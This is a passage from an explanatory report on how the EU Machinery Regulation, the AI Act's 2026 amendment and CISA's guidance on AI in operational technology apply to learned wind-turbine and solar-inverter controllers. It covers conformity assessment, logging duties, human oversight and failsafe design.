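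The wording fits the narrower interpretation better. In ordinary language, a model that always gives the same output for the same input is not evolving. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour, which makes little sense for a model that cannot change. The Commission's guide to the regulation might settle the question, but the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions describes only draft chapters. Until it is settled, a manufacturer that skips the independent assessment risks having to repeat the approval process after the turbines are on sale. Even under the narrower interpretation, a frozen protection function might count as a "logic unit", a separate category with its own assessment procedures.

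The general requirements for control systems apply however "self-evolving" is interpreted. Errors in the control logic and failed wireless connections must not lead to hazardous situations. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create such a situation, including during a learning phase. Machines must also keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

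Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. For a wake-steering controller that learns during operation, a fixed cap on yaw offsets, enforced by ordinary software, is an obvious way to meet the requirement to stay within the defined space. A software-based safety system that makes decisions must record data about them and keep the data for a year. That is long enough to investigate an emergency stop but too short for fatigue, which may take many years to break a blade. Owners who use wake steering therefore have good reason to keep their yaw offset logs for much longer than the law requires.

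A digital change to an existing turbine, such as adding wake steering, can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it increases a risk, and the turbine then needs further measures to protect its mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A controller that stays within the turbine's original load limits should not meet this definition, so the load simulations for the safety case would also be useful legal evidence.

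### Machinery's separate regime

Before the 2026 amendment, a learned safety function in a machine could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed requirements. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of those requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover human oversight, logging, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

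In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but the detailed AI provisions will not yet apply.

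The dispute over frozen models affects these later requirements too. They will apply to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that needs independent assessment. If a frozen protection function needs no such assessment, the new AI requirements for machinery may not apply to it either.

A learned emergency stop at a designated utility's wind farm could still fall under the critical-infrastructure route. The European Parliament and Council included a rule for systems that fall under both routes, but it covers only products in the part of the Act from which machinery has just been removed. It is therefore unclear which requirements would take priority.

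| Case | AI Act's critical-infrastructure category, if the owner is designated | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance predictor | Probably outside, unless it replaces safety inspections | Probably no independent assessment if it only gives advice |
| Wake-steering controller | Unclear; depends on how one judges its failures | General control requirements; independent assessment unlikely if it has no safety function |
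| Learned protection function | Very likely high-risk | Independent assessment if it keeps learning; disputed if frozen |

Learned arc detectors may fall outside both regimes. An inverter is not machinery in this sense because its main task involves no moving parts, and a household with a rooftop array is not a critical entity. Some inverters contain radio equipment, which has its own EU rules, but the 2026 amendment excludes products that need independent assessment only because of radio interference or similar risks unrelated to health and safety. Ordinary electrical-safety law still applies, but it is odd that a hypothetical emergency stop could face stricter AI rules than a fire-prevention function already installed on roofs.

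The amendment could make it easier to gather evidence from working turbines. Member states may now allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, provided they set detailed rules for the tests and notify the Commission first. A manufacturer could use such a test to run a learned protection function alongside the conventional one and compare their outputs, without letting the learned function control the brakes.

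### The joint guidance on industrial AI

Outside the EU, the most relevant official document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the guidance cited in earlier sections. "Operational technology" means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a wind farm's SCADA system. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, wrote the guidance. They state that all the actions it describes are voluntary.

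The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and how to develop it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool for the job, or whether established technology would do.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and regular audits.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They suggest safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points at which a person can step in. A controller that works within approved limits and calls an operator when it reaches them seems consistent with that advice. A literal reading of the limit on active control would rule out wake steering, because nobody can approve a new yaw command every ten seconds.

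The agencies also want owners to know how a model's false alarms compare with the base rate of real faults. The earlier example, in which only one alarm in 38 was real, shows why this comparison is more useful than a high accuracy figure.

The agencies ask for the failsafe measures mentioned in the first section, a fallback and switching thresholds. They also ask owners to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system and to include its failures in their emergency procedures. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, test intervals or response times, so owners have to derive these for each turbine or solar plant.

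The agencies recommend that owners use contracts to require vendors to disclose any AI built into a product, report signs that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions. Owners should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. For a maintenance predictor, the agencies prefer a design in which the plant sends data out and the model has no standing access to the control network, so an attacker who takes over the model would have no direct route to the turbines.

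The agencies also advise owners to keep updating models with new operating data, which they expect to reduce false alarms and missed faults. Frequent updating can hide a slowly failing bearing, so owners who follow this advice also need the frozen reference model described earlier.
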